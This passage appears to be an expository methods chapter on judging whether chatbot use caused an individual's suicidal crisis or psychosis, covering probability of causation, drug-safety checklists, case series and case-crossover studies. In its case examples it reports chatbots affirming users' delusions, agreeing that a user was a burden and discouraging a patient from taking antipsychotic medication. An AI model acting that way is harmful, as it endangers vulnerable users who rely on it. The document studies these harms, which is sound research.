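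*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a more extreme example, in which an exposed person dies during a study and their unexposed twin dies later in the same study. Both are dead by the end, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the exposure shortened the exposed twin's life.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on an injury law blog, disputes that this undermines the doubling rule, arguing that researchers can calculate relative risks within time windows after the first exposure. This would help if the chatbot made attempts cluster in the first few weeks, but not in the example above, where the rate of attempts is 1.5 times as high in every month, so every window gives one third. Greenland and Robins describe a similar case, in which an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. The death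 rate doubles throughout, so the formula gives 50 percent in any short window, while the true figure is 100 percent.

Another Tortini post argues that such objections are "potentially true" but that the person making the claim still has the burden of proof. That argument is about who should bear the uncertainty and does not make the formula more accurate.

Counting every hastened case ignores how much earlier the harm occurred. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier at the Somme who dies from a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The probability that the bullet caused his death is 100 percent, although he may have lost only ten seconds of life. When timing matters, they suggest estimating the average amount of life or health lost, which requires a good comparison group but no assumption about how the exposure works.

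### Why the doubling rule disfavours people at high risk

Now let the baseline risk vary while the chatbot always adds one percentage point, or ten attempts per 1,000 users.

| Baseline risk | Risk with chatbot | Relative risk | Attempts per 1,000 users | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 | 11 | 91% |
| 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 30 | 33% |
| 20% | 21% | 1.05 | 210 | 5% |

The chatbot adds the same number of attempts in each row. Under the doubling rule, all 11 people in the top row would win and all 210 in the bottom row would lose. To reach a relative risk of 2, a chatbot would need to add only one attempt per 1,000 users at a baseline of 0.1 percent, but 200 per 1,000 at a baseline of 20 percent. A company's chatbot could therefore add many attempts among the people most at risk without ever reaching that threshold.

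The low figure in the bottom row is correct if the chatbot protects nobody and brings no attempts forward, because a person picked from the 210 then has a 5 percent chance of being one of the ten. But a yes-or-no rule based on that probability treats ten unidentifiable victims among 210 people as no victims at all. Greenland and Robins discuss a 1980s proposal by the US politician Orrin Hatch to pay every exposed case full compensation multiplied by the attributable fraction. If full compensation is V, the people in each row would receive 10V in total, for example 30 × 1/3 × V in the middle row. This removes the bias against people at high risk but still undercounts attempts brought forward.

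Research has not settled whether chatbots add the same amount of risk at every baseline. If they multiplied the risk by 1.5 instead, the formula would give one third in every row, and at a baseline of 20 percent there would be 100 added attempts per 1,000 users. A relative risk estimated in the general public therefore cannot simply be applied to people with Dana's history. Greenland and Robins warn that attributable fractions depend on how common other causes and contributing factors are in the population studied.

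The formula is also less informative when the baseline is high, as it is for the people whose cases are most likely to raise the question of causation. In the bottom row, if the chatbot protected nobody, 200 of the 210 attempts would have happened during the year anyway, though the chatbot could have hastened any of them. It could also have protected up to 200 people. The probability of causation could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent, compared with 91 to 100 percent in the top row.

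### Which group Dana belongs to

The one-third figure used so far is for "people like Dana", but her age, depression, earlier attempt and job loss each put her in a different group, with its own baseline and relative risk. Applying a group's probabilities to Dana requires assuming that she is similar enough to the people in the data, which Dawid and Musio (2021) call exchangeability in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*.

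Suppose that half the people in the trial were isolated when it began, and that the researchers report the two halves separately.

| Group | Attempts with chatbot | Attempts without | Relative risk | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated (500 in each arm) | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Not isolated (500 in each arm) | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Everyone (1,000 in each arm) | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 33% |

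An isolated user now passes the doubling rule, although the group as a whole fails it. People who were not isolated did better with the chatbot, so the assumption that it never protects anyone is false. At least 15 of the isolated users' attempts would not have happened without the chatbot, so it caused at least 15 of all 30 attempts. For a user whose circumstances nobody recorded, the lower bound on the probability of causation therefore rises from one third to one half. Dawid and colleagues derive the general rule, and Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, obtains narrower bounds by combining trial and observational data with similar measurements.

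A characteristic used to divide people into groups has to be present before the exposure. Dana stopped answering her friends only as her chatbot use increased, so classifying her as isolated on that evidence would treat a possible effect of the chatbot as something that was already true of her.

Freedman and Stark (1999), in *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, object to the doubling rule partly because individuals differ in ways that group studies do not capture. Tian and Pearl reply that narrowing the group to match every detail of a person would leave a group of one, in which the probability of causation is either 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. They would narrow it only to the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist.

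This rule is workable, but its answer depends on which studies exist. An isolated user's lower bound rose from 33 to 60 percent when the researchers split the results, although nothing about the user had changed. The probability of causation reflects what an assessor knows about a case, so two careful assessors with different data can reach different figures.

Narrow groups also contain few people, which makes their risks hard to estimate precisely. Even in the full trial of 2,000, with 30 attempts against 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.9 to 2.6. The formula then gives a probability of causation anywhere from zero to about 60 percent, before any allowance for protection or acceleration. Splitting the trial by age, diagnosis and job loss would leave groups with one or two attempts each. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds assume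 researchers know the risks exactly.

### What a transcript can add

Personal evidence can first of all show whether the harm took a route that the exposure is known to affect. Suppose for the moment that the chatbot protects nobody, and that it raises the risk only by causing weeks of bad sleep. In the trial, 400 of the 1,000 users sleep badly, compared with 200 of the 1,000 non-users. In both arms the risk of an attempt is 6 percent for bad sleepers and 1 percent for everyone else:

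With the chatbot: 400 × 6% + 600 × 1% = 24 + 6 = 30 attempts  
Without the chatbot: 200 × 6% + 800 × 1% = 12 + 8 = 20 attempts

All ten extra attempts must be among the 24 made by users who slept badly. If Dana's messages show her awake at 3 a.m. for weeks, her probability of causation rises from 33 percent to 10/24, or 42 percent. If she had slept normally throughout, it would fall to zero. The time stamps are informative only because the trial also measured sleep. Because losing a job also disturbs sleep, the right figures for Dana would come from people who, like her, had recently lost a job.

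Dawid and colleagues show that data on an intermediate step such as sleep can lower the upper bound, even if nobody recorded how the person in question slept. The lower bound stays the same. If we allow that the chatbot may protect some people, the sleep data narrow the range from 33–100 percent to 33–87 percent. This holds only if the chatbot affects the risk of harm entirely through sleep, and if nothing confounds the effect of the chatbot on sleep or of sleep on harm. The first condition would fail if the chatbot also agreed with Dana that she was a burden.

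The content of the conversations is harder to turn into a number. Suppose Dana wrote in her last message that the chatbot had convinced her that her family would be better off without her, and that such a message appears in 60 percent of the cases that a chatbot caused and 20 percent of those it did not. The message is three times as likely in a caused case, so it raises the odds of causation from 1:2 to 3:2, and the probability from 33 to 60 percent. If a note she wrote to a friend before opening the chatbot that night showed that she had already decided, it would lower the odds that that night's conversation caused the harm, but not necessarily the odds that the conversations of the previous six weeks did.

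The arithmetic is simple, but no study can measure the 60 and 20 percent directly, because researchers would need past cases already sorted into those a chatbot caused and those it did not. Sorting them would require knowing whether each person would have been harmed without the chatbot, which is as unobservable in those cases as it is in Dana's. Anyone who uses Dana's transcript to move from a group figure to a verdict on her case is estimating those two percentages by judgement, whether or not they write them down.

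## Judging a single case: checklists, case reports and health records

Drug safety specialists routinely make this kind of judgement. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, a hospital, a regulator or the manufacturer has to decide whether the medicine was responsible. Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026) report in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* that assessors mostly use clinical judgement, alone or with a standard tool. One common tool, the Naranjo scale, turns the answers to ten questions into a score. Another, the WHO-UMC system from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, sorts cases into categories. Both depend mainly on four tests: whether the harm followed the exposure, whether something else could explain it, whether it eased when the exposure stopped, and whether it came back when the exposure resumed.

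### Dana's score on the Naranjo scale

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) wrote the questions in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* for drugs, so the questions need some adapting for a chatbot. Suppose that Dana spends two weeks in hospital without her phone after her second attempt, and that her suicidal thoughts ease. Suppose also that she had never used a chatbot before her first attempt. The table contains shortened versions of the ten questions, the points from the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, and two sets of scores for this invented case. "Don't know" always scores 0.

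| Question | Yes | No | Cautious rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the harm follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
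| 7. Did blood tests show a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 9. Did an earlier exposure have a similar effect? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 4 |

The raters differ on questions 3 and 8. Dana improved without the chatbot and got worse as her use rose, so the generous rater answers yes to both. The cautious rater answers "don't know", because hospital treatment could explain the improvement, and getting worse could have led Dana to use the chatbot more. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". Both raters' totals fall between 1 and 4, so both call the chatbot a possible cause.

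Some of these points are almost automatic. Anyone who attempts suicide after using a chatbot gets two points for timing, and another if a hospital record confirms the attempt, although the record is not evidence of what caused it. Timing is more informative when the harm is an illness whose start can be dated. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and treated him for six weeks. His chatbot use cannot have started the illness, though it may have affected its later course.

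Question 5 matters most for people already at risk. Dana's depression and job loss could have led to an attempt without the chatbot, so her case loses one point, whereas a case with no other plausible cause would gain two. This three-point difference is the same whether her baseline risk over the six weeks was 0.1 percent or 20 percent, because the scale doesn't account for baseline risk. The verdict is also sensitive to this one answer. If the generous rater answered "don't know" to question 5, the total would rise to 5 and the chatbot would become a probable cause.

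All ten questions have the same answers, and so produce the same score, whether the chatbot caused Dana's crisis that spring, worsened it, merely accompanied it or delayed it. The scale also does not cover the claim that a better chatbot would have prevented the attempt, because Naranjo and colleagues excluded "therapeutic failures" from their definition of an adverse reaction.

### The WHO-UMC categories

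The WHO-UMC system uses six categories instead of points. The assessor classifies a case as certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (while waiting for more information) or unassessable (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017, *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*). The published guidance is deliberately loose, which leaves room for clinical judgement.

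*Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), from New Zealand's medicines regulator Medsafe, gives similar definitions. A reaction is "certain" only if the timing is plausible, no other illness or substance could explain it, the patient recovered on stopping the medicine, and the reaction came back on restarting, if restarting was appropriate. It must also be a recognisable effect of the medicine or a clearly identifiable clinical event. For "probable", another explanation need only be unlikely. Dana's depression and job loss are likely explanations, so her case meets neither standard and is again rated "possible". An assessor still waiting for her chat log could call the case "conditional".

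### Stopping and restarting

Drug safety specialists call the stopping test dechallenge and the restarting test rechallenge. These tests work well for a stable condition that changes only when the drug does. A suicidal crisis often passes by itself, and people tend to stop using the AI system, or enter hospital, when the crisis is at its worst. Improvement therefore often follows whether or not the system caused the crisis.

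The stopping test adds little in such a case, as the odds calculation used earlier for Dana's last message shows. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the probability of causation starts at one third, or odds of 1:2. If 80 percent of crises caused by a chatbot ease within two weeks of stopping it, but 70 percent of other crises also ease within two weeks, improvement multiplies the odds by 80/70 and raises the probability from 33 to only 36 percent. For a skin rash that fades after the drug is stopped in 90 percent of drug-caused cases and 10 percent of others, the same test would raise the probability from 33 to 82 percent.

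A relapse on restarting would be stronger evidence, but no doctor could ethically return a suicidal patient to a suspected cause to see what happened. Patients sometimes restart on their own, but if Dana went back to the chatbot in the autumn because she was sleeping badly again, whatever was keeping her awake could also cause a new crisis. Her depression had also recurred before without any chatbot.

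The placebo question has no clear counterpart for chatbots. A sugar pill keeps the ritual of taking a drug without the active ingredient, but nobody knows which part of a conversation is the active ingredient. A chatbot that kept Dana company and never agreed that she was a burden would test the effect of agreeing, but it might have effects of its own.

### When the person has died

If Dana had died, nobody could stop or restart her exposure, offer a substitute or see whether a different dose changed the outcome. Questions 3, 4, 6 and 8 would all score 0, and question 7 has no equivalent for a chatbot. Suppose every remaining answer favoured causation except that she had another possible cause. Her score would be

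1 (conclusive reports) + 2 (timing) − 1 (other causes) + 1 (earlier reaction) + 1 (objective evidence) = 4.

So an at-risk person's death could never be rated above "possible", even if research had shown conclusively that chatbots can cause suicide. A death with no other possible cause could score 7, or "probable", but not "definite".

Selvaraj, Chairez and colleagues (2013) encountered this limit in *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System*, which examined a rare cancer in patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel illness. They found 37 cases, and 24 of the 26 patients whose survival status was known had died. On the Naranjo scale, every drug scored 1 or 2 for every patient who had taken it. Infliximab, whose US label carries a prominent warning about this cancer, and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin were both rated "possible". The WHO categories did not separate the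 drugs either.

A third tool, by Kramer and colleagues, did better, rating the antibiotics "unlikely" because doctors had prescribed them for decades without any link to this type of cancer. That rating depended on evidence from outside the 37 cases about general causation (whether a drug can cause the harm at all). Chatbots have no such record yet, so a "possible" rating for a death gives almost no information about how likely it is that the chatbot contributed.

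### How far raters agree

Naranjo and colleagues mainly wanted to make assessments consistent. They had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 published cases using only general definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of raters agreed on 41 to 57 percent of the cases. When the same people used the scale six weeks later, agreement rose to between 83 and 92 percent. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, rose from 0.21–0.37 to 0.69–0.86.

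That was a large improvement, but the question about alternative causes still produced the most disagreement. Naranjo and colleagues pointed out that the raters could all agree and still be wrong, because no independent standard exists for which reactions a drug caused. They checked the scale against the expert opinion of three of the paper's own authors.

Later results for checklists are less encouraging. Mouton and colleagues had four experienced raters assess 48 suspected drug reactions using either the WHO-UMC categories or the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.61 with the looser WHO-UMC system and 0.27 with the flowchart. Among other problems, the raters did not know how to proceed through the flowchart when the patient had died.

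Researchers have begun to build frameworks for AI harms, usually to describe them. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes classifying cases by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and features of the system. It explicitly does not assume causality, so it would help a clinic classify Dana's case but not decide whether the AI system caused the harm. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* covers why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their functioning. This information could inform a causal assessment. A checklist that graded causation would also need to record the person's baseline risk and specify the alternative to the exposure, neither of which the Naranjo scale does.

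### Three published cases with competing causes

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman treated for psychosis at the University of California, San Francisco. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but not of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT, and spent another sleepless night asking it to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother.

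She recovered within days and relapsed three months later. Other possible causes changed at the same times as her AI use, so although the sequence resembles a natural test of stopping and restarting, it doesn't isolate the AI system's effect.

| | First episode | Recovery | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Heavy use, replies encouraged the delusion | In hospital | Heavy use, little encouragement |
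| Prescribed stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Sleep | Severe loss | Medication for sleep | Limited by air travel |
| Antipsychotic drug | None | Taking it | Stopped |

Applied literally, the Naranjo scale would give ChatGPT 5 points, or "probable": two for timing, one for improvement, two for recurrence and one for objective evidence, minus one for other causes. The stimulant would score at least as high, because the woman stopped and restarted it too. Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring each possible cause separately and treating the one with the highest score as the most likely, which would neither rule out ChatGPT nor establish it as the cause.

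Pierre and colleagues take the second episode, which arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, as support for the view that chatbots may be coincidental, but they conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot clearly helped to form her delusions before the first admission. The logs are good evidence that its replies shaped what she believed, but much weaker evidence that she would otherwise have stayed well after two nights without sleep while taking a stimulant. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, one of the psychiatrists, Karthik Sarma, offers the comparison of a patient of his who takes many showers when becoming manic, although the showers do not cause the mania.

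*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case with an even stronger competing cause. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening and played down the possibility of mania. Shah and Morrin call any contribution by the chatbot to his illness speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause.

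A narrower claim, that the chatbot's advice led the same man to refuse medication, is easier to examine. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and cited the chatbot's advice. In the transcript, ChatGPT did discourage him from taking it, and he accepted the drug after admission, when his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT. But he refused it again weeks later in another hospital, after a period of restricted chatbot use, so he might have refused the first time without that advice. He also reported that a different language model, given the same prompt, told him to see a doctor. That makes a safer alternative plausible, although a reply to one prompt may differ from a reply late in a long conversation.

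*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a mild fever, delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her phone held thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Tests found no underlying physical disease, though she had probably had a viral infection. She had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and she had earlier symptoms of anxiety and depression and a family history of mood disorder.

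Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and the final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder. An assessor who closed the case in the first month would have missed the strongest clue to the underlying course of her illness. The diagnosis makes it less likely that the chatbot caused an illness she would never otherwise have had. The chatbot may still have brought the first episode forward, perhaps by keeping her awake, since she later recalled talking to it for five hours at night.

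### What the case series found

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The search covered records from September 2022 to June 2025, looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 126 patients. Two assessors read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients). Six cases involved suicidality or self-harm. Another 32 patients appeared to use chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to relieve loneliness.

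Mentions of chatbots increased over the period. The study's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks part of the increase in potentially harmful cases came from clinicians becoming more aware of the technology, and that many other cases were never recorded in the notes. The researchers say they do not know what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot.

The largest search by number of patients comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) identified 28 cases in which chatbot use worsened psychosis among 215,712 patients, or 0.013 percent. They rated 18 as amplifier cases, in which the chatbot worsened existing symptoms, and three as catalyst cases, in which it triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were in a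 first psychotic episode. This is compatible with the low number of catalyst cases, because a first episode often follows other mental health problems, and 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment.

To be counted in the 0.013 percent, a patient had to receive mental health care at Vanderbilt, have a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and mention AI to a clinician who recorded it in words that the search covered. Two raters then had to conclude from the notes that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. The figure is therefore not the rate at which chatbots worsen psychosis. Dana would not be counted, because she has depression without psychosis.

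Losing cases in this way is a form of ascertainment bias, in which the chance of detecting a case depends on something other than whether it happened. Suppose that chatbots had worsened psychosis in 280 of the patients, half of them told a clinician, and clinicians recorded one in five of those reports in searchable words. The search would find 28 cases (280 × 0.5 × 0.2). These proportions are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The count could also be too high, since the raters may have included patients whose psychosis would have taken the same course without a chatbot.

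The same bias could affect comparisons within the series. Of the 28 patients counted as cases, 17 were in a first episode, compared with only 3 of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned neutral AI use, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that early psychosis may make people especially vulnerable to harmful chatbot use. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask more questions at a first episode, while a recipe search may come up only after months of appointments. The 28 cases also cannot be used to test whether chatbot use worsens psychosis, because raters counted a case only if they judged that it had.

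In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) examined 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, 95 from people writing about themselves and 90 from people writing about someone else. Clinicians at King's College London found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Because everyone in the sample had reported harm, the proportions cannot be applied to chatbot users in general.

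The raters agreed perfectly on which reports mentioned a death by suicide, but kappa was only 0.35 on whether a report described the first appearance of a new mental illness. They gave the same answer 74 percent of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 60 percent agreement:

(74 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.35.

Knowing whether an illness was new is central to judging the course the person was already on, but short accounts written after the event rarely establish this. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, which may explain why only 9 percent of second-hand reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55 percent of first-hand reports.

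News coverage is a still weaker basis for judging causes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles on 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with the relevant details, 35 concerned a suicide, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. Only 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. Hudon's percentages are of articles rather than people, so a death that ten outlets covered counts ten times. Academic reviews can also inflate case counts. The numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* include an expert letter and a review of other studies.

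These collections are still useful for raising a signal, which in drug safety means a suspicion strong enough to investigate. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that a signal typically requires more than one report. Assessors then weigh the series as a whole using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list of considerations such as consistency and timing. Reports of chatbots affirming users' delusions, often alongside lost sleep, now come from several countries and kinds of source. That pattern justifies asking patients about chatbot use and testing the suspected mechanism. It doesn't establish how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar users stayed well, or what would have happened to any patient in the series without the chatbot.

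### What a transcript adds to a clinical history

Patients may tell a doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. *The Parallel Consultation* describes this gap as missing clinical evidence. The 13-year-old's parents learned about her messages only after they took her phone. A full transcript can show when heavy use began, who first raised a false belief, and whether the chatbot challenged it or built on it. In the UCSF case, the transcript included both ChatGPT's warnings and its encouragement, which a patient recovering from psychosis might not have recalled accurately.

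A complete chat log matters because, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, risk tends to build over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. An excerpt from Dana's last night would show the chatbot agreeing that she was a burden, but would leave out the earlier nights when she may have brought up the idea herself, or when the chatbot persuaded her to call a crisis line. In Hudon's review, most of the news articles with a recorded evidence type relied on chat logs or screenshots, and selected screenshots don't show what came before them.

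Even a long transcript may be incomplete. Shah and Morrin found no sign that their patient had asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, but they note that he could have done so in a chat they did not see. In the UCSF case, the stimulant prescription and the long shift on call were central to the medical history, but a chatbot log would include them only if the patient had typed them in. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise clinicians to go through excerpts with the patient and to check whether heavy use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records.

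A log also does not show what effect a reply had, and it does not cover the hours Dana spent away from the chatbot, including any night when she felt just as hopeless and went to sleep.

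## Case-crossover studies: the hours before a crisis against the same person's earlier hours

A case-crossover study compares the hours before a crisis with earlier hours in the same person's life. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced the design in 1991 to find out what triggers heart attacks. Researchers recruit only people who have had the event. For each person, they record the exposure in a hazard window just before the event and in one or more earlier control windows. If the exposure triggers the event, it should turn up more often in the hazard windows than in the control windows.

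*A Formal Causal Interpretation of the Case-Crossover Design* (Shahn, Hernán and Robins, 2020) describes a well-known early example. In 1993, Mittleman and colleagues asked heart attack patients about their physical activity and estimated that the risk of a heart attack was 5.9 times as high in the hour after vigorous exertion as at other times.

This is a self-controlled design, which compares a person's exposed time with the same person's unexposed time. Anything that stays the same between the windows cancels out, whether or not anyone measured it. For Dana, that includes her genes, her history of depression, her attempt at 21 and, if both windows fall after it, the loss of her job. The consequences of losing the job, such as shrinking savings and worsening sleep, do not cancel out.

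### Counting the people whose use changed

Suppose researchers study 400 people who had a suicidal crisis and compare the 48 hours before each person's crisis with the same 48 hours a week earlier. The numbers are invented.

| | Intensive use a week earlier | No intensive use a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive use just before the crisis | 60 | 90 |
| No intensive use just before the crisis | 45 | 205 |

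The 60 people who used the chatbot intensively both times and the 205 who did so neither time drop out, because their use did not change. The estimate is the ratio of the two remaining groups, which statisticians call discordant pairs:

odds ratio = 90 / 45 = 2.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 2.9.

To see why this ratio estimates the relative risk, let p be a person's chance of using the chatbot intensively in any 48 hours, r the baseline risk of a crisis in that time, and RR the relative risk. The chances of the two patterns are then

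intensive use only before the crisis: p × (1 − p) × RR × r  
intensive use only a week earlier: (1 − p) × p × r

Dividing the first by the second leaves RR, because the baseline risk cancels. People at very high risk therefore do not distort the result as they would in a comparison with healthier people.

The odds ratio is about timing, though. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) note in *Core Concepts*, a review of self-controlled designs, that researchers traditionally present these designs as a way to answer "why now" and other designs as a way to answer "why me". An odds ratio of 2.0 could come from a chatbot that brought every crisis forward by two weeks, or from one that caused crises in people who would otherwise have recovered.

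### When distress drives the use

The calculation also assumes that p is the same in both windows unless the chatbot has an effect. This assumption is the one most likely to fail for people already at risk. In the table, 105 people used the chatbot intensively a week before the crisis and 150 did so just before it. If use rose only because people were growing more distressed, the study will give an odds ratio of 2.0 even if the chatbot harmed nobody.

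There is good evidence that behaviour changes in this way before an attempt. For *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues interviewed 349 patients at five US medical centres and compared the six hours before each attempt with the same six hours on the previous day. Drinking, painful events involving other people, a growing sense of being a burden and communications about suicide were all associated with the attempt. Messages to a chatbot about suicide are communications of this kind, so they would become more common in the last hours even if the replies made no difference.

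Help-seeking also rises before a suicide attempt. In *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt*, patients had more appointments, both attended and missed, close to an attempt. Some people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues turned to AI because they feared burdening others, a feeling that intensifies before an attempt.

Researchers can adjust for distress if they measure it in both windows. A chat log alone isn't enough, because it doesn't cover the hours Dana spent away from the chatbot. But if the chatbot's replies deepened her distress, adjusting for it would hide part of the harm, because it compares only hours when she was equally distressed.

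### What studies of alcohol and antidepressants found

Research on alcohol is the closest precedent. Bagge and Borges (2017), in *Acute Substance Use as a Warning Sign for Suicide Attempts*, interviewed 363 patients in a Mississippi hospital within a week of a suicide attempt. Of these, 120 had drunk alcohol in the 24 hours before the attempt, and 77 had done so in the 24 hours before that. The published figures imply that 58 drank only in the later period and 15 only in the earlier one, which gives an odds ratio of 3.9.

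To account for worsening circumstances, Bagge and Borges adjusted for other drugs and for negative life events, using a list of 33. Such events were much more common on the day of the attempt (234 patients against 137). After these adjustments, the odds ratio for alcohol rose slightly, to 4.4, so the recorded events do not explain the association between drinking and attempts. Despair that follows no particular event might explain it, since people also drink because they feel desperate.

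Other studies agree about alcohol. *Alcohol as an acute risk factor for recent suicide attempts* (2013) reports an odds ratio of 6.3 among 192 patients after a similar adjustment, and *A meta-analysis of acute use of alcohol and the risk of suicide* gives 7.0 across seven studies, four of them case-crossover. *A dose-response estimate for acute alcohol use and risk of suicide attempt* (2017) found that each drink raised the risk by 30 percent among 272 patients from 17 countries. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but reverse causation could bias all of these studies in the same way, because someone in greater despair may drink more.

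Antidepressants are a harder test, because doctors prescribe them when patients are getting worse. Björkenstam, Möller and colleagues (2013), in *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide*, examined more than 5,800 suicides in Sweden, comparing the 28 days before each death with the same 28 days a year earlier. They found that 228 people had started an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, only in the period before death, and 63 only in the earlier period. The paper's text gives an odds ratio of 3.7, although one of its tables gives 2.9. The odds ratio was highest 8 to 11 days after starting the drug, at 9.7, with a wide confidence interval from about 3 to 32.

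Björkenstam and colleagues call worsening depression their main limitation and say they cannot tell how much it affected the result. They tried to gauge its effect by repeating the analysis for tricyclics, an older type of antidepressant, and found an odds ratio of 2.0. Dividing the SSRI odds ratio of 3.7 by 2.0 gives 1.85, which suggests an extra risk from SSRIs, but a rough confidence interval for that figure runs from 0.7 to 5, so the data are compatible with no difference between the drugs.

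They also argue that worsening illness should produce a risk that falls steadily after the prescription, whereas the risk peaked in the second week. But a depression that was still deepening when the doctor prescribed the drug could produce the same peak, especially if the drug had not yet begun to work. The choice of control period makes it even harder to separate the drug's effect from the illness's, because many people who were severely depressed when they died may have been well a year earlier and had no reason to start an antidepressant.

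### Correcting for a trend in use

Chatbot use can rise for reasons unrelated to distress, such as a new model or an exam season. In 1995 the epidemiologist Samy Suissa proposed the case-time-control design to account for such trends. Researchers match each person in crisis with someone who has had no crisis, then compare the second person's chatbot use in the same two periods.

Suppose that among 400 comparison people, 60 used the chatbot intensively only in the later window and 40 only in the earlier one. Their odds ratio of 1.5 cannot reflect a crisis, since they had none, so the researchers treat it as the trend and divide by it:

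corrected odds ratio = 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because the trend is uncertain. The confidence interval now runs from 0.8 to 2.3, so the study can no longer rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

The correction also assumes that use would have risen equally in both groups. *The case-time-control design* (1998), a later paper by Suissa, stresses that the method is valid only under a specific model with its own conditions. Bots and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail if the people who have the event are sicker and so use more of a drug in the period leading up to it. With chatbots, the same odds ratio of 2.0 could arise in either of these ways:

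trend 1.5 × deterioration 1.33 × chatbot effect 1.0 = 2.0  
trend 1.5 × deterioration 1.0 × chatbot effect 1.33 = 2.0

We can get the 1.5 from the comparison group, but we cannot use that group to divide the remaining 1.33, because its members did not go through the deterioration that preceded the crises.

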